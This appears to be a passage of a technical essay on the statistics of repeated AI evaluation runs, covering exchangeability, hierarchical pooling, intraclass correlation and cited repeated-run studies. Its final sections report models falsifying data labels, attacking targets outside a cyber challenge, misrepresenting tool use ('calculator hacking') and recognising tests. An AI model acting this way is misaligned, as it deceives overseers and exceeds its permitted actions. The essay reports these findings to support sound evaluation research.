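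These tosses are not fully exchangeable, because the probability of two heads is 34% when both tosses are of coin A and about 30% when one toss is of each coin. *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (Rebaudo, Lin and Müller, 2021) shows more generally that the correlation within a group is at least as high as the correlation across groups if the groups can continue without end and outcomes are equally correlated within each group.

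Outcomes are partially exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same when someone reorders the outcomes within each group. Let N items have R runs each, and let sᵢ be the number of failures on item i. Under partial exchangeability by item, the probability of the full record depends only on the counts s₁, …, s_N. For design B, publishing the count for each scenario therefore keeps all the relevant information, while publishing only the total of six loses some of it.

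De Finetti's theorem extends to this case. If every item could be run without limit,

P(full record) = ∫ Πᵢ θᵢ^sᵢ (1 − θᵢ)^(R − sᵢ) dμ(θ₁, …, θ_N)

where Π multiplies the terms for all N items. Each item has its own latent rate θᵢ, and the mixing distribution μ covers all these rates jointly. If μ makes the rates equal, the runs are fully exchangeable. If μ makes the rates independent, runs of one item carry no information about another. Rebaudo and colleagues describe both of these as degenerate extremes.

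De Finetti allowed any number of groups, such as tosses of one coin by different people or at different temperatures. He noted that if the range of groups were unlimited, a forecast would typically concern a new group, about which all the information would be indirect. An evaluator forecasting failures on a scenario that nobody has written yet is in this position, because none of the 200 runs used that scenario.

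### Full, no and partial pooling

Full pooling gives every item the same failure rate. Without pooling, each item's estimated rate comes only from its own runs. Partial pooling gives each item its own rate but also uses results from the other items.

A case study from Stan, a statistical software project, compares the three methods on 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. It also lists their results for the rest of the season, so readers can check the estimates. The last column below gives the root-mean-square error over all 18 players.

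| Method | Estimate for the best start (18 hits) | Estimate for the worst start (7 hits) | Typical error for the rest of the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Partial pooling | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Full pooling | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Actual rate, rest of season | 0.35 | 0.20 | |

No pooling did worst because it treated lucky and unlucky starts as skill. Full pooling did about as well as partial pooling, which suggests that the players' skills varied much less than their early results.

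Full pooling would work badly for the individual scenarios in design B, because it would forecast a 3% failure rate for the scenario that failed five times out of five. No pooling can badly distort the total, even with a prior that looks harmless for one scenario. With a uniform prior for each scenario, five passes out of five give an estimated failure rate of 14%, as in the earlier table of priors. The average estimate over the 40 scenarios is then 16%, although the model failed only 3% of its runs.

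### A latent rate for each item

A hierarchical model is the usual way to do partial pooling. It has two levels:

1. Each item's latent rate θᵢ comes from a distribution that all the items share.
2. Given θᵢ, each run of item i fails independently with probability θᵢ.

The evaluator does not know the shared distribution, so it also needs a prior. Fortini and Petrone explain that an evaluator can justify this statistical model by judging the runs to be partially exchangeable and the items to be exchangeable with one another.

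The second judgement can fail even if the first holds. In Fortini and Petrone's example, several hospitals give patients the same treatment, and nothing distinguishes one hospital from another in advance. If each hospital instead gives a different dose, the hospital labels carry information, and the prior should treat hospitals with similar doses as having similar success rates. Likewise, an evaluator who varies how clearly the scenarios forbid deletion should include that clarity in the statistical model.

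Suppose the shared distribution is a Beta distribution with mean φ, and let κ be the sum of its two parameters. For known φ and κ, the earlier rule for Beta priors gives this estimate for an item with s failures in R runs:

(s + κφ) / (R + κ) = w × (s / R) + (1 − w) × φ, where w = R / (R + κ)

This is a weighted average of the item's own failure rate and the group's rate. The group's rate has the same weight as κ extra runs, so the estimate for an item with few runs moves a long way towards it. The table shows this for items that each fail 40% of their runs, in a group with φ = 10% and κ = 20.

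| Runs of the item | Failures | Weight on the item's own record | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 20% | 16% |
| 50 | 20 | 71% | 31% |
| 500 | 200 | 96% | 39% |

The evaluator estimates φ and κ from all the items together. If the items' failure rates are close, the estimate of κ is high and the items are almost fully pooled. If the rates are far apart, the estimate of κ is low and each item's estimated rate stays close to its observed rate.

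A small number of items gives only a rough estimate of κ. For the 18 baseball players, the middle 80% of the distribution for κ ran from about 25 to 210. The choice of shared distribution also matters. In the case study, replacing the Beta distribution with a bell-shaped one for the logarithm of the odds lowered the estimate for the player with the best start from 0.32 to 0.29. The tidyverse guide suggests a distribution with heavier tails if an evaluator suspects a few items are abnormally easy or hard.

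### The variance of a score

Many evaluators want one score for the whole test rather than a rate for each item. Let p̂ᵢ be the share of item i's runs that fail. The score is the average of p̂₁ to p̂_N. It varies because a different set of items would have different latent rates, and because new runs of the same items would have different outcomes.

Define the between-item variance as V = Var(θ) and the within-item variance as W = E[θ(1 − θ)], both taken over the shared distribution. For one item:

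- Given θᵢ, the observed rate p̂ᵢ has mean θᵢ and variance θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)/R. The average of this variance over items is W/R.
- The mean θᵢ itself varies from item to item, with variance V.

By the law of total variance, the variance of p̂ᵢ is the sum of these two parts, V + W/R. If the items are independent draws from the shared distribution, averaging N of them divides the variance by N:

Var(score) = (V + W/R) / N

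More runs of each item reduce only the second term, while more items reduce both. Miller therefore advises that running each item more times helps little once W/R is much smaller than V. If the latent rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Running each item twice instead of once then cuts the variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in single-run outcomes that comes from differences between items:

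ρ = V / (V + W)

It is also the correlation between two runs of one item, by O'Neill's earlier formula. The variance of θ described uncertainty about a single latent rate in that formula, but here it describes the spread of rates across items.

Two tests can have the same average score and different intraclass correlations. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set was about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were valid. The models were more consistent across repeats of a table question than of an argument question, and their performance also varied more from one table question to the next than from one argument question to the next.

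Substituting V = ρ(V + W) and W = (1 − ρ)(V + W) into the variance formula gives

Var(score) = ( (V + W) / (NR) ) × ( 1 + (R − 1)ρ )

For pass-or-fail outcomes with mean μ, the total V + W is μ(1 − μ), so the first factor is the ordinary binomial variance for NR independent runs. The second factor is the design effect, the multiple by which repeated runs of the same items inflate that variance. It is the same factor as in the earlier variance formula for correlated runs, applied here to the R runs of each item.

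Dividing R by the design effect gives the effective number of runs per item. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which applies the same calculation to repeated ratings by language models, points out that this number never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, a million runs of one item give less information than one run on each of two items.

### Design B worked in full

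In design B, one of the 40 scenarios failed all five of its runs, another failed one run, and the other 38 never failed. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* gives estimators for V and W that need only these counts.

The estimate of W is the average over items of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ), multiplied by R/(R − 1) to correct for the small number of runs. Scenarios that always fail or always pass contribute nothing. Only the scenario with one failure does:

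W = (1/40) × (5/4) × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.005

The sample variance of the 40 observed rates is

( 0.97² + 0.17² + 38 × 0.03² ) / 39 = 0.0257

Some of this comes from chance in the runs, and subtracting that part, W/5 = 0.001, leaves V = 0.0247. The intraclass correlation is then 0.0247 / 0.0297, or 0.83, and the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.83, or about 4.3. For forecasting new scenarios, the 200 runs give about as much information as 46 independent ones.

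The data therefore support three different standard errors, depending on how the between-item variance enters the calculation.

| Calculation | Between-item part | Within-item part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all 200 runs | V/200 | W/200 | 1.2 percentage points |
| Forecast new scenarios | V/40 | W/200 | 2.5 percentage points |
| Describe these 40 scenarios | 0 | W/200 | 0.5 percentage points |

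The pooled calculation divides V by 200, which would be right if the evaluator had drawn 200 scenarios and run each one once. Design B has only 40 scenarios, so V must be divided by 40 when the target is new scenarios. When the target is these 40 scenarios, V drops out, because another round of testing would use the same scenarios. The pooled standard error is therefore about half the right size for new scenarios and more than twice the right size for these 40.

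An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of 3% runs from −2% to 8% for new scenarios, which includes impossible negative rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova warn against this method for small tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). The CLT is the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. The curve is a poor fit for 40 scenarios, 38 of which have a rate of zero. A rough alternative is the Wilson formula with 46 runs instead of 200, which gives an interval of about 0.7% to 12.6%.

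Even this interval depends heavily on the one scenario that failed five times. Without it, the overall failure rate falls from 3% to 0.5%. The estimate of V also falls to zero, as does the intraclass correlation, which was 0.83, so the remaining data show no sign that the scenarios differ. An evaluator should report that the result depends on this scenario, and should read its transcripts before relying on any formula.

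With the same numbers, a hierarchical model of design B that uses a Beta distribution would have κ = (1 − ρ)/ρ, or about 0.2. It would estimate a failure rate of 96% for the scenario that always failed and 0.1% for each scenario that never did. An earlier example used a fixed prior equivalent to 100 imaginary runs, and its estimate after five failures out of five was only 5.7%. The hierarchical model avoids this mistake because it estimates from the 40 scenarios how widely the rates can vary.

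More runs would hardly improve the forecast for new scenarios. With unlimited runs of the same 40 scenarios, the standard error would still be about 2.5 percentage points. With 200 scenarios and one run of each, it would be 1.2. But writing a good scenario can cost far more than running it. If a new scenario costs c times as much as a run, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* shows that the best number of runs per scenario for a fixed budget is

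R = √( cW / V )

For design B, five runs per scenario would be the best choice if a scenario cost about 124 times as much as a run.

### Two targets for one score

The standard errors of 2.5 and 0.5 percentage points are both correct, but they measure different kinds of uncertainty. In an example from Wang, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and each gives the same answers every time. The second model is certainly better on these 100 questions, but a new set of 100 could easily reverse the result, because each model's score would vary by about five points from set to set.

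Evaluators can easily arrive at the smaller figure by accident, for example by treating design B as five rounds of 40 runs. The scenario that always fails adds one failure to each round, and the other failure falls in one of the rounds, so four rounds have a failure rate of 2.5% and one has 5%. These rates have a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for their average. The rounds agree closely because they all contain the same scenarios, so their agreement gives no information about how other scenarios would turn out.

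Wang criticises evaluations that report only this kind of variation between rounds, and thinks that reporting it alone is enough only when people care about the specific questions. Examples are a driving test with published questions and a list of important open problems. A fixed set of safety tests that every new version of a model must pass would be similar.

NIST reaches a similar conclusion and recommends that evaluators state which kind of accuracy they are estimating. It notes that two models can differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of similar questions.

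The two targets are also the ends of a range. If the 40 scenarios are a random sample from a finite list of M scenarios, and the target is the average failure rate over the whole list, the variance is

(1 − 40/M) × V/40 + W/200

When M is 40, the list contains only the tested scenarios and the standard error is 0.5 percentage points. It is 1.8 for a list of 80 and 2.4 for a list of 400, and it approaches 2.5 as the list grows. An evaluator who knows which list the scenarios came from can therefore tell which standard error applies.

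### Related scenarios and shared copies

The variance formula assumes that the items are independent draws. This assumption fails if an evaluator writes ten basic scenarios and makes four versions of each, because versions of one scenario will probably have similar failure rates. The evidence is then closer to ten draws than to forty. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlations within each group of related questions. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering made the standard error about three times as large.

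Rewording a prompt raises a similar problem. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats different wordings as exchangeable only if they all measure the same thing. They must keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. A rewording that changes any of these is better treated as a new item.

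Runs of different items can also share a copy of the model. Suppose five copies each run all 40 scenarios once, and the evaluator arranges the results in a table with a row for each scenario and a column for each copy. Partial exchangeability requires the probability to stay the same when the results within any single row are reordered, so it ignores which copy produced each result. For tables like this, Rebaudo and colleagues recommend a weaker assumption, separate exchangeability, which requires the probability to stay the same only when whole rows or whole columns are reordered. If one copy is faulty, failures will tend to occur in its column, and running more scenarios on the same five copies will not remove the resulting uncertainty.

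### Scenarios chosen by hand

The larger standard error assumes that the scenarios are a sample from some population, which Miller calls "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". A critic can object that no such sampling took place, because someone wrote the 40 scenarios and perhaps chose those that seemed most likely to make a model delete files. Nobody knows what the population contains or how likely each member was to be chosen, so it is unclear what the 2.5 percentage points measure.

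*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* acknowledges that this criticism applies to its own data. It used the most recent programming problems on a public website and describes them as "a census of one window rather than a random draw". It calls the population interpretation of its results an idealisation and also reports results for the fixed set of problems.

The objection does not apply to the fixed-set reading, which covers only the scenarios that the evaluator tested. This reading assumes only stable failure rates and independent runs, so its standard error of 0.5 percentage points is valid however the evaluator chose the scenarios. But its conclusion is much narrower. A company deciding whether to let a model manage its files needs to know how often the model would fail on those files, and a precise figure for 40 invented scenarios does not measure that.

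A follower of de Finetti could also reply that exchangeability is a judgement and does not require random sampling. If the same author plans to write a 41st scenario in the same way, an evaluator can reasonably judge it exchangeable with the first 40 and use the larger standard error, with the scenarios this author would write as the population. This reply is sound, but it does not extend to customers' tasks, which come from a different source. Customers will probably see fewer failures than 3% if the author looked for situations that tempt a model to delete files, but they may see more if the author overlooked a common situation in which the model fails. Neither standard error includes this error, and adding more scenarios by the same author would not reduce it.

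An evaluator can partly solve the problem by defining a population of scenarios and sampling from it. They can write several hundred scenarios, or collect them from records of use, and then draw 40 at random. They can also write a program that combines file types, instructions and obstacles at random. The 2.5 percentage points then describe the uncertainty about a definite set of scenarios, and critics can inspect that set and argue about whether it resembles the tasks that matter to them.

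## What repeated-run studies have measured

The variance formula for a test score has two unknown parts, the variance between items (V) and the variance between runs of one item (W). Zhou, Wen and colleagues estimated both for 16 language models in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*

### Sixteen models on 99 programming problems

The researchers took the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode, a programming practice website, as of 22 March 2026. They ran every model on each problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one. They set the temperature to 0.3 wherever the provider let users set it. A run passed only if LeetCode's judge accepted the program. GPT-4.1 returned nothing for one problem under one prompt, so they dropped that problem for every model, which left 99 problems and 15,840 judged runs.

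For the average model, about 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs, either all passes or all failures. The median intraclass correlation was 0.74 under the detailed prompt. This median and those below cover 14 models and exclude two that had unusual or inconsistent settings.

To get an interval for new problems, Zhou and colleagues drew 99 problems at random with replacement, drew five runs from each, also with replacement, and recalculated the score. They did this 2,000 times and used the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. For the median model, this interval was 2.05 times as wide as the one from pooling all 495 runs. For the fixed set of 99 problems, the pooled interval was 1.96 times too wide. The table gives three models' results under the detailed prompt, with interval widths in percentage points.

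| Model | Pass rate | Intraclass correlation | Pooled interval | Interval for new problems | Interval for these 99 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.59 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.78 | 8.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.95 | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

In simulations based on three of the models, the pooled 95% interval contained the true pass rate for the broader population of problems only 60% to 72% of the time. With the wider intervals, 12 of the 15 differences between adjacent models in a ranking of all 16 were too small to establish at the 95% level.

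### The variance ceiling

More runs can remove W from the score's variance but not V. Zhou and colleagues therefore define a variance ceiling, which compares the variance after one run of each item with the variance after unlimited runs:

ceiling = (V + W) / V = 1 + W/V

This ceiling is also one divided by the intraclass correlation. An interval's width scales with the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition can narrow it by at most 1 − 1/√ceiling. The median model's ceiling was 1.34, which allows a 14% reduction. The highest was 1.71, for Gemini 3 Flash, which allows 23%.

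The next table shows this calculation for the median model. Its last column gives the number of problems that would produce the same precision with one run each.

| Runs of each of the 99 problems | Total runs | Interval narrower than with one run by | Equivalent number of problems with one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0% | 99 |
| 2 | 198 | 7% | 113 |
| 5 | 495 | 11% | 124 |
| 10 | 990 | 12% | 128 |
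| Unlimited | Unlimited | 14% | 133 |

Thirty-four additional problems would therefore be worth as much as endless repetition of the original 99.

The ceiling depends on the test and the model. It was similar under the minimal prompt, with a median of 1.29, but the whole study used a low temperature. At a higher temperature, runs of the same problem would probably differ more, which would raise the ceiling. A benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would also raise it. The ceiling is 3 in the earlier example with latent rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and about 1.2 in Design B, where almost every scenario always passed or always failed.

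LeetCode's judge adds some noise. About 7% of runs failed because the program exceeded the time limit, and the same program can finish in time on one submission but not on another. This noise counts towards W, so the ceiling for the models alone may be slightly lower. The results cover single answers in Python and may not carry over to agents that take many steps.

Caching would violate the study's assumption of conditional independence and could raise the intraclass correlation towards 1. It could in principle explain Qwen-Turbo's correlation of 0.95, but the correlation would be just as high if the model solved most problems either nearly every time or almost never. Pass rates differed by at most 1.4 percentage points between the five run labels, but this comparison cannot detect caching because caching affects all the labels equally.

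### More variation than the binomial predicts

*Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a paper by Buran and Čadek for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, also reports signs that runs of one item are not independent. They found overdispersion, meaning that success counts varied more than a binomial distribution predicts, in repeated results on both AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools.

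Overdispersion is always relative to a predicted rate. Buran and Čadek predicted rates with a Rasch model, which comes from educational testing and gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty. *HoF-Bench*, a later study that they worked on, sets out a version of it. If model i has ability aᵢ and task j has difficulty dⱼ, the success probability pᵢⱼ satisfies

log( pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) ) = α + aᵢ − dⱼ

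where α sets the overall level. The simplest version treats the n runs of model i on task j as independent, each with probability pᵢⱼ. The beta-binomial version draws a separate rate for each pairing of a model with a task, from a Beta distribution with mean pᵢⱼ. As before, κ is the sum of that distribution's two parameters. The variance of the number of successes is then

n pᵢⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ) × ( 1 + (n − 1) / (κ + 1) )

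so a small κ means high overdispersion. With a predicted rate of 50%, four independent runs all have the same result 12.5% of the time. At κ = 1 they do so 55% of the time.

The beta-binomial version fitted much better on both benchmarks. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, but Buran and Čadek concluded that standard methods substantially underestimate the uncertainty in comparisons between agents.

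### Dependent runs or a poor model of difficulty

This result could mean that runs of one task influence one another or share a hidden cause, which would make a binomial standard error too small even for a single task. It could also mean that a model's overall ability and a task's difficulty are not enough to predict how well that model does on that task.

Suppose two models are equally able and two tasks are equally hard. The first model always solves task A and never solves task B, and the second does the reverse. The Rasch model predicts a 50% pass rate for all four pairings, so four runs of each should usually give a mixture of passes and failures. Instead, every pairing gives four passes or four failures. The data look extremely overdispersed, even though the runs of each pairing are i.i.d. with a pass rate of 0 or 1.

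The beta-binomial formula cannot distinguish correlation between runs from an unknown rate for each pairing. It is de Finetti's formula with a Beta mixing distribution, so both descriptions give the same probabilities.

In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten AI models could find 95 known security flaws in published software, with four runs for each model and flaw in each of two conditions, or 7,600 runs in all. On their measure of how well a statistical model predicts data left out of the fit, the beta-binomial Rasch model scored 155 points higher than the binomial one, with a standard error of 21. They take this as confirmation that repeated runs are more correlated than binomial sampling allows.

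They also fitted a binomial model that lets flaws differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. The gap fell by more than a quarter, to 110 points, although this model still treats the runs as independent. This suggests that poor fit, rather than correlation between runs, explains part of the overdispersion. The rest could come from further differences between flaws or from real dependence between runs.

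AISI likewise found that a beta-binomial model fitted better than a binomial one on GAIA, a test of AI agents. Agents solved many of the tasks on every run or on none. Such differences between tasks could explain the better fit even if the runs were independent.

A direct test would run one model on one task in several separate sessions. Suppose an evaluator does 40 runs, in eight sessions of five, and half of them pass. If the runs are i.i.d., most sessions should have two or three passes. If every session has either five passes or none, the runs within a session are not independent. An error in the difficulty model could not cause this pattern, because every run uses the same AI model and the same task. Without such data, overdispersion is a good reason to widen intervals for comparisons across tasks, but it is weak evidence against pooling runs of one task.

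### Choosing which prompt to run next

The LeetCode study gave every problem the same number of runs. An evaluator can often do better by assigning runs to the items whose results remain uncertain. In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on two sets of prompts at a temperature of 1.

The first case compared answers from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano to 80 prompts from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests. A third model judged which answer was better. After 50 runs of each prompt, the estimated average probability that the judge would prefer GPT-4o-mini was between 51% and 53%. At temperature zero, the judge had preferred it on 41 of the 80 prompts, or 51%, so repetition barely changed the average. Repetition did show how the prompts differed, which a single run of each could not have done. The most likely number of prompts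 on which GPT-4o-mini would win at least 75% of the time was 23.

In the second case, which concerned safety, GPT-4o-mini received 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark and refused 98 of them at temperature zero. Based on 50 runs of each request, the number of requests it would refuse more than 95% of the time was most likely 94. At least one request almost never led to a refusal.

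Meeting the 95% threshold takes many runs because Longjohn and colleagues gave each prompt its own prior, with no partial pooling. Under their prior, after ten refusals in ten runs, there is still a 31% chance that the refusal probability is 95% or lower. If a model refused all 100 requests ten times each, the expected number of requests above the threshold would be only 69. After 50 refusals in 50 runs, the chance falls to about 2%. They suggest a hierarchical model as future work.

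Their sequential method starts from the variance of this count. If γ is the current probability that a prompt falls below the threshold, the prompt contributes γ(1 − γ) to the variance. A prompt with γ = 0.5 contributes 0.25, while one with γ = 0.99 contributes about 0.01. Before each run, the algorithm picks the prompt whose next result should reduce the total variance most.

On the MT-Bench prompts, the estimated count was fairly stable after an average of 35 runs per prompt, or 2,800 in total. When every prompt got the same number of runs, the estimate was still changing after 50 per prompt, or 4,000 in total. The method therefore saved roughly 30% of the runs or more. It saved no significant number on the harmful requests, because nearly all of those prompts had high refusal rates, and confirming that a rate was above 95% took many runs.

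These savings come from 1,000 simulated evaluations that drew stored answers at random. Random drawing removes any trend over time, so the simulations do not show how the method would perform on a service that drifts. The method also makes a raw pooled rate misleading. If one prompt always leads to a refusal and another does so half the time, ten runs of the first and 90 of the second give a pooled refusal rate of about 55%, although the average over the two prompts is 75%. The evaluator has to calculate a rate for each prompt and then average those rates.

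### Exchangeable questions instead of exchangeable runs

In *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026) apply de Finetti's theorem to the questions in a benchmark. They tested six small open-weight models on MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each model answered each question once, always with its most probable option, so the study provides no data on variation between runs.

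Let X̄ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and let θ be the latent rate. The gap between the observed score and its expected value has two parts:

X̄ − E[θ] = (X̄ − θ) + (θ − E[θ])

Adding questions reduces sampling error but not latent variation, which is the variation that makes exchangeable outcomes positively correlated. In one illustration with 2,000 questions and a Beta(50, 50) distribution for θ, the standard deviation is about 1.1 percentage points for sampling error and 5.0 for latent variation. With a hundred times as many questions, the standard deviation of the sampling error would fall to 0.1 and that of the latent variation would stay at 5.0.

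On MMLU, the latent variation comes from differences between subjects. Qwen3 8B's accuracy, for example, ranged from 45% in its worst subject to 94% in its best. The 95% margin of error for its average over subjects would be 0.7 percentage points if all its answers were independent. Lin and colleagues give a margin of 4.7 points after allowing for variation between subjects. Some of the increase comes from the cautious upper bound in their method, but an ordinary calculation from the spread of the 57 subject scores still gives about 3.2 points.

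The latent part disappears when an evaluator uses a random subset to estimate the score on the full benchmark. Let X̄ₙ be the score on n questions and X̄_N the score on all N. Then

X̄ₙ − X̄_N = (X̄ₙ − θ) − (X̄_N − θ)

and θ cancels. If the model's latent rate is unexpectedly high, it raises both scores by the same amount. Lin and colleagues prove that, with 95% confidence, the gap is at most

√( (N − n) / (2nN) × ln 40 )

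For 5,000 of the 14,042 questions, this is 1.5 percentage points. In random subsets of that size drawn from the six models' real answers, the gap was within about 1.1 points 95% of the time.

Choosing the questions at random gives a guarantee similar to that from the earlier random choice of machines and times, whether or not anyone considers the questions exchangeable. Taking the first 5,000 questions from a file sorted by subject would not give this guarantee.

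A random 50 of an evaluator's 200 runs can give a good estimate of the rate over all 200 even if a faulty server handled every run, because the fault affects the subset and the full set alike. Agreement between the two is therefore no evidence that the rate would hold on a working server.

### More runs or more items

The LeetCode and MMLU results both suggest that evaluators who want to forecast performance on new tasks gain more from adding items than from repeating runs. With 5,000 runs on MMLU, asking 5,000 questions once each estimates the full score to within 1.5 percentage points. Asking 1,000 questions five times each would leave a margin of 4.1 points, because these models gave the same answer every time.

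This advice can reverse when new problems are expensive to write. With the median values of V and W from the LeetCode study, the earlier formula for the best number of runs gives more than one once a new problem costs about 3.5 times as much as a run. Because runs come in whole numbers, a second run is worthwhile only when a problem costs about seven times as much as a run. Five runs are best at about 88 times. A mistake in the cost estimate widens the interval only slightly. Suppose an evaluator used five runs based on that estimate. The interval would be 1.3% wider than the best possible if problems actually cost ten times as much, and 9% wider if they cost a tenth as much.

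An evaluator cannot estimate W or the intraclass correlation from single runs, so a few repeated runs are useful even when new items are easy to obtain. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs of each item. Their estimate of the intraclass correlation from two runs on half of the problems differed from the value on the other half by about 0.1 on average. Using all five runs reduced this difference only to 0.08, so much of it came from differences between the two sets of problems.

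For a fixed set of items, only more runs can reduce the error, and they can also make benchmark rankings steadier. *Do Repetitions Matter?* (2025) reports that using three runs instead of one reduced the standard error by only about 5%, but that two runs removed about 83% of the ranking reversals found with single runs. This is probably because all the models answered the same questions, so differences in difficulty affected them all and the noise between runs had more influence on their order.

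Repeated runs also matter when a user will rely on a model many times. Suppose two tests each show a 10% failure rate. In the first, every item fails 10% of its runs, while in the second, one item in ten always fails and the rest never do. Running each item once cannot distinguish these tests, but the chance that ten runs of a randomly chosen item all succeed is 35% in the first and 90% in the second.

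Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, examined how few runs such a forecast needs. They took ten of the 80 stored runs for each task and tried to predict how often 60 runs in a row would succeed. The simplest method treats each task's observed success rate as its true rate, and its average error was 12.0 percentage points. It fails because a task with a true rate of 95% has a 60% chance of passing all ten runs. The method then predicts that 60 runs in a row are certain to succeed, when the real chance is under 5%. Fitting a mixture of Beta distributions to all the tasks together reduced the average error to 4.9 points.

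The number of tasks still limited the precision. Tironi and colleagues calculated 95% intervals from five runs of each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, and the intervals were 25 to 30 percentage points wide.

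## From test runs to deployed copies

A forecast of 60 successes in a row assumes that future runs will resemble past ones. Evaluators mostly care about deployed runs, which serve real users. A test result applies to a deployed run only if the evaluator judges that run exchangeable with the test runs. Exchangeability among the test runs does not guarantee this.

For example, suppose a model deletes files only in folders with more than 10,000 files, and no test folder is that large. The test runs can pass every permutation test and give a failure rate of zero, but a customer with a folder that large will still lose files.

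### Changed inputs, tools and users

A small change in a prompt's wording can alter a failure rate by more than the reported uncertainty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, describes a test by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. The model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, but in none of 20,000 runs when the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate labels would do. Those 20,000 runs give a 95% upper limit of 0.015% on the failure rate with the explanation. The observed rate without it was 0.17%, about eleven times that limit.

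UK AISI found a similar effect when it gave the same model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. The model attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

The effect of an instruction also depends on the model. OpenAI tested models on simulated office work with and without a policy that tells them when to ask the user for approval. The policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator therefore can't measure the effect of an instruction on one model and apply the same correction to the next.

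Safeguards around the model also affect refusal rates. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares several configurations of the same weights. With the separate biological classifiers turned off, an early variant rarely refused requests about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them, as did every variant with the full production safeguards. Pooling these variants would give a refusal rate that doesn't match any of them.

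Testers often replace an agent's real tools with imitations so that mistakes do no damage. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes a simulator for customer-service agents, acknowledges that this leaves delays, stored records and side effects untested. For example, an agent that retries after a slow response might pay the same refund twice. Imitation tools that always answer at once would not reveal this.

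Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how much such differences matter at OpenAI. They took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they graded its real conversations in the same way.

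The forecasts generally came within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. This comparison covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

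Williams and colleagues also separated two sources of forecast error. They measured the effect of the testing environment by having GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own past conversations and comparing the result with its real rate. They measured the effect of changed inputs by comparing its replies in those conversations with its replies in conversations from the time of GPT-5.2. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

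The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. A binomial standard error doesn't account for this kind of mistake, so a very large sample would only have made the wrong forecast look more certain.

The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the test software and the production software, which they have since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce, because their responses depend on files and services outside the conversation. In a separate study of coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a language model simulated the tools' responses. A judge asked to pick the real session from a pair at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, after the researchers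 gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services.

Some users also deliberately choose inputs that cause failures. If the model always fails in design B's worst scenario, a hostile user who finds that scenario can send it every time and raise the failure rate in their own runs from 3% to 100%. A random sample of ordinary use gives little information about the failure rate such a user can cause.

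### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It threatens exchangeability because a model that recognises tests may behave differently in them than in deployment. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests.

Most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own runs into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of runs from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. A model can therefore tell the difference when asked, but it may not do so unprompted during a test.

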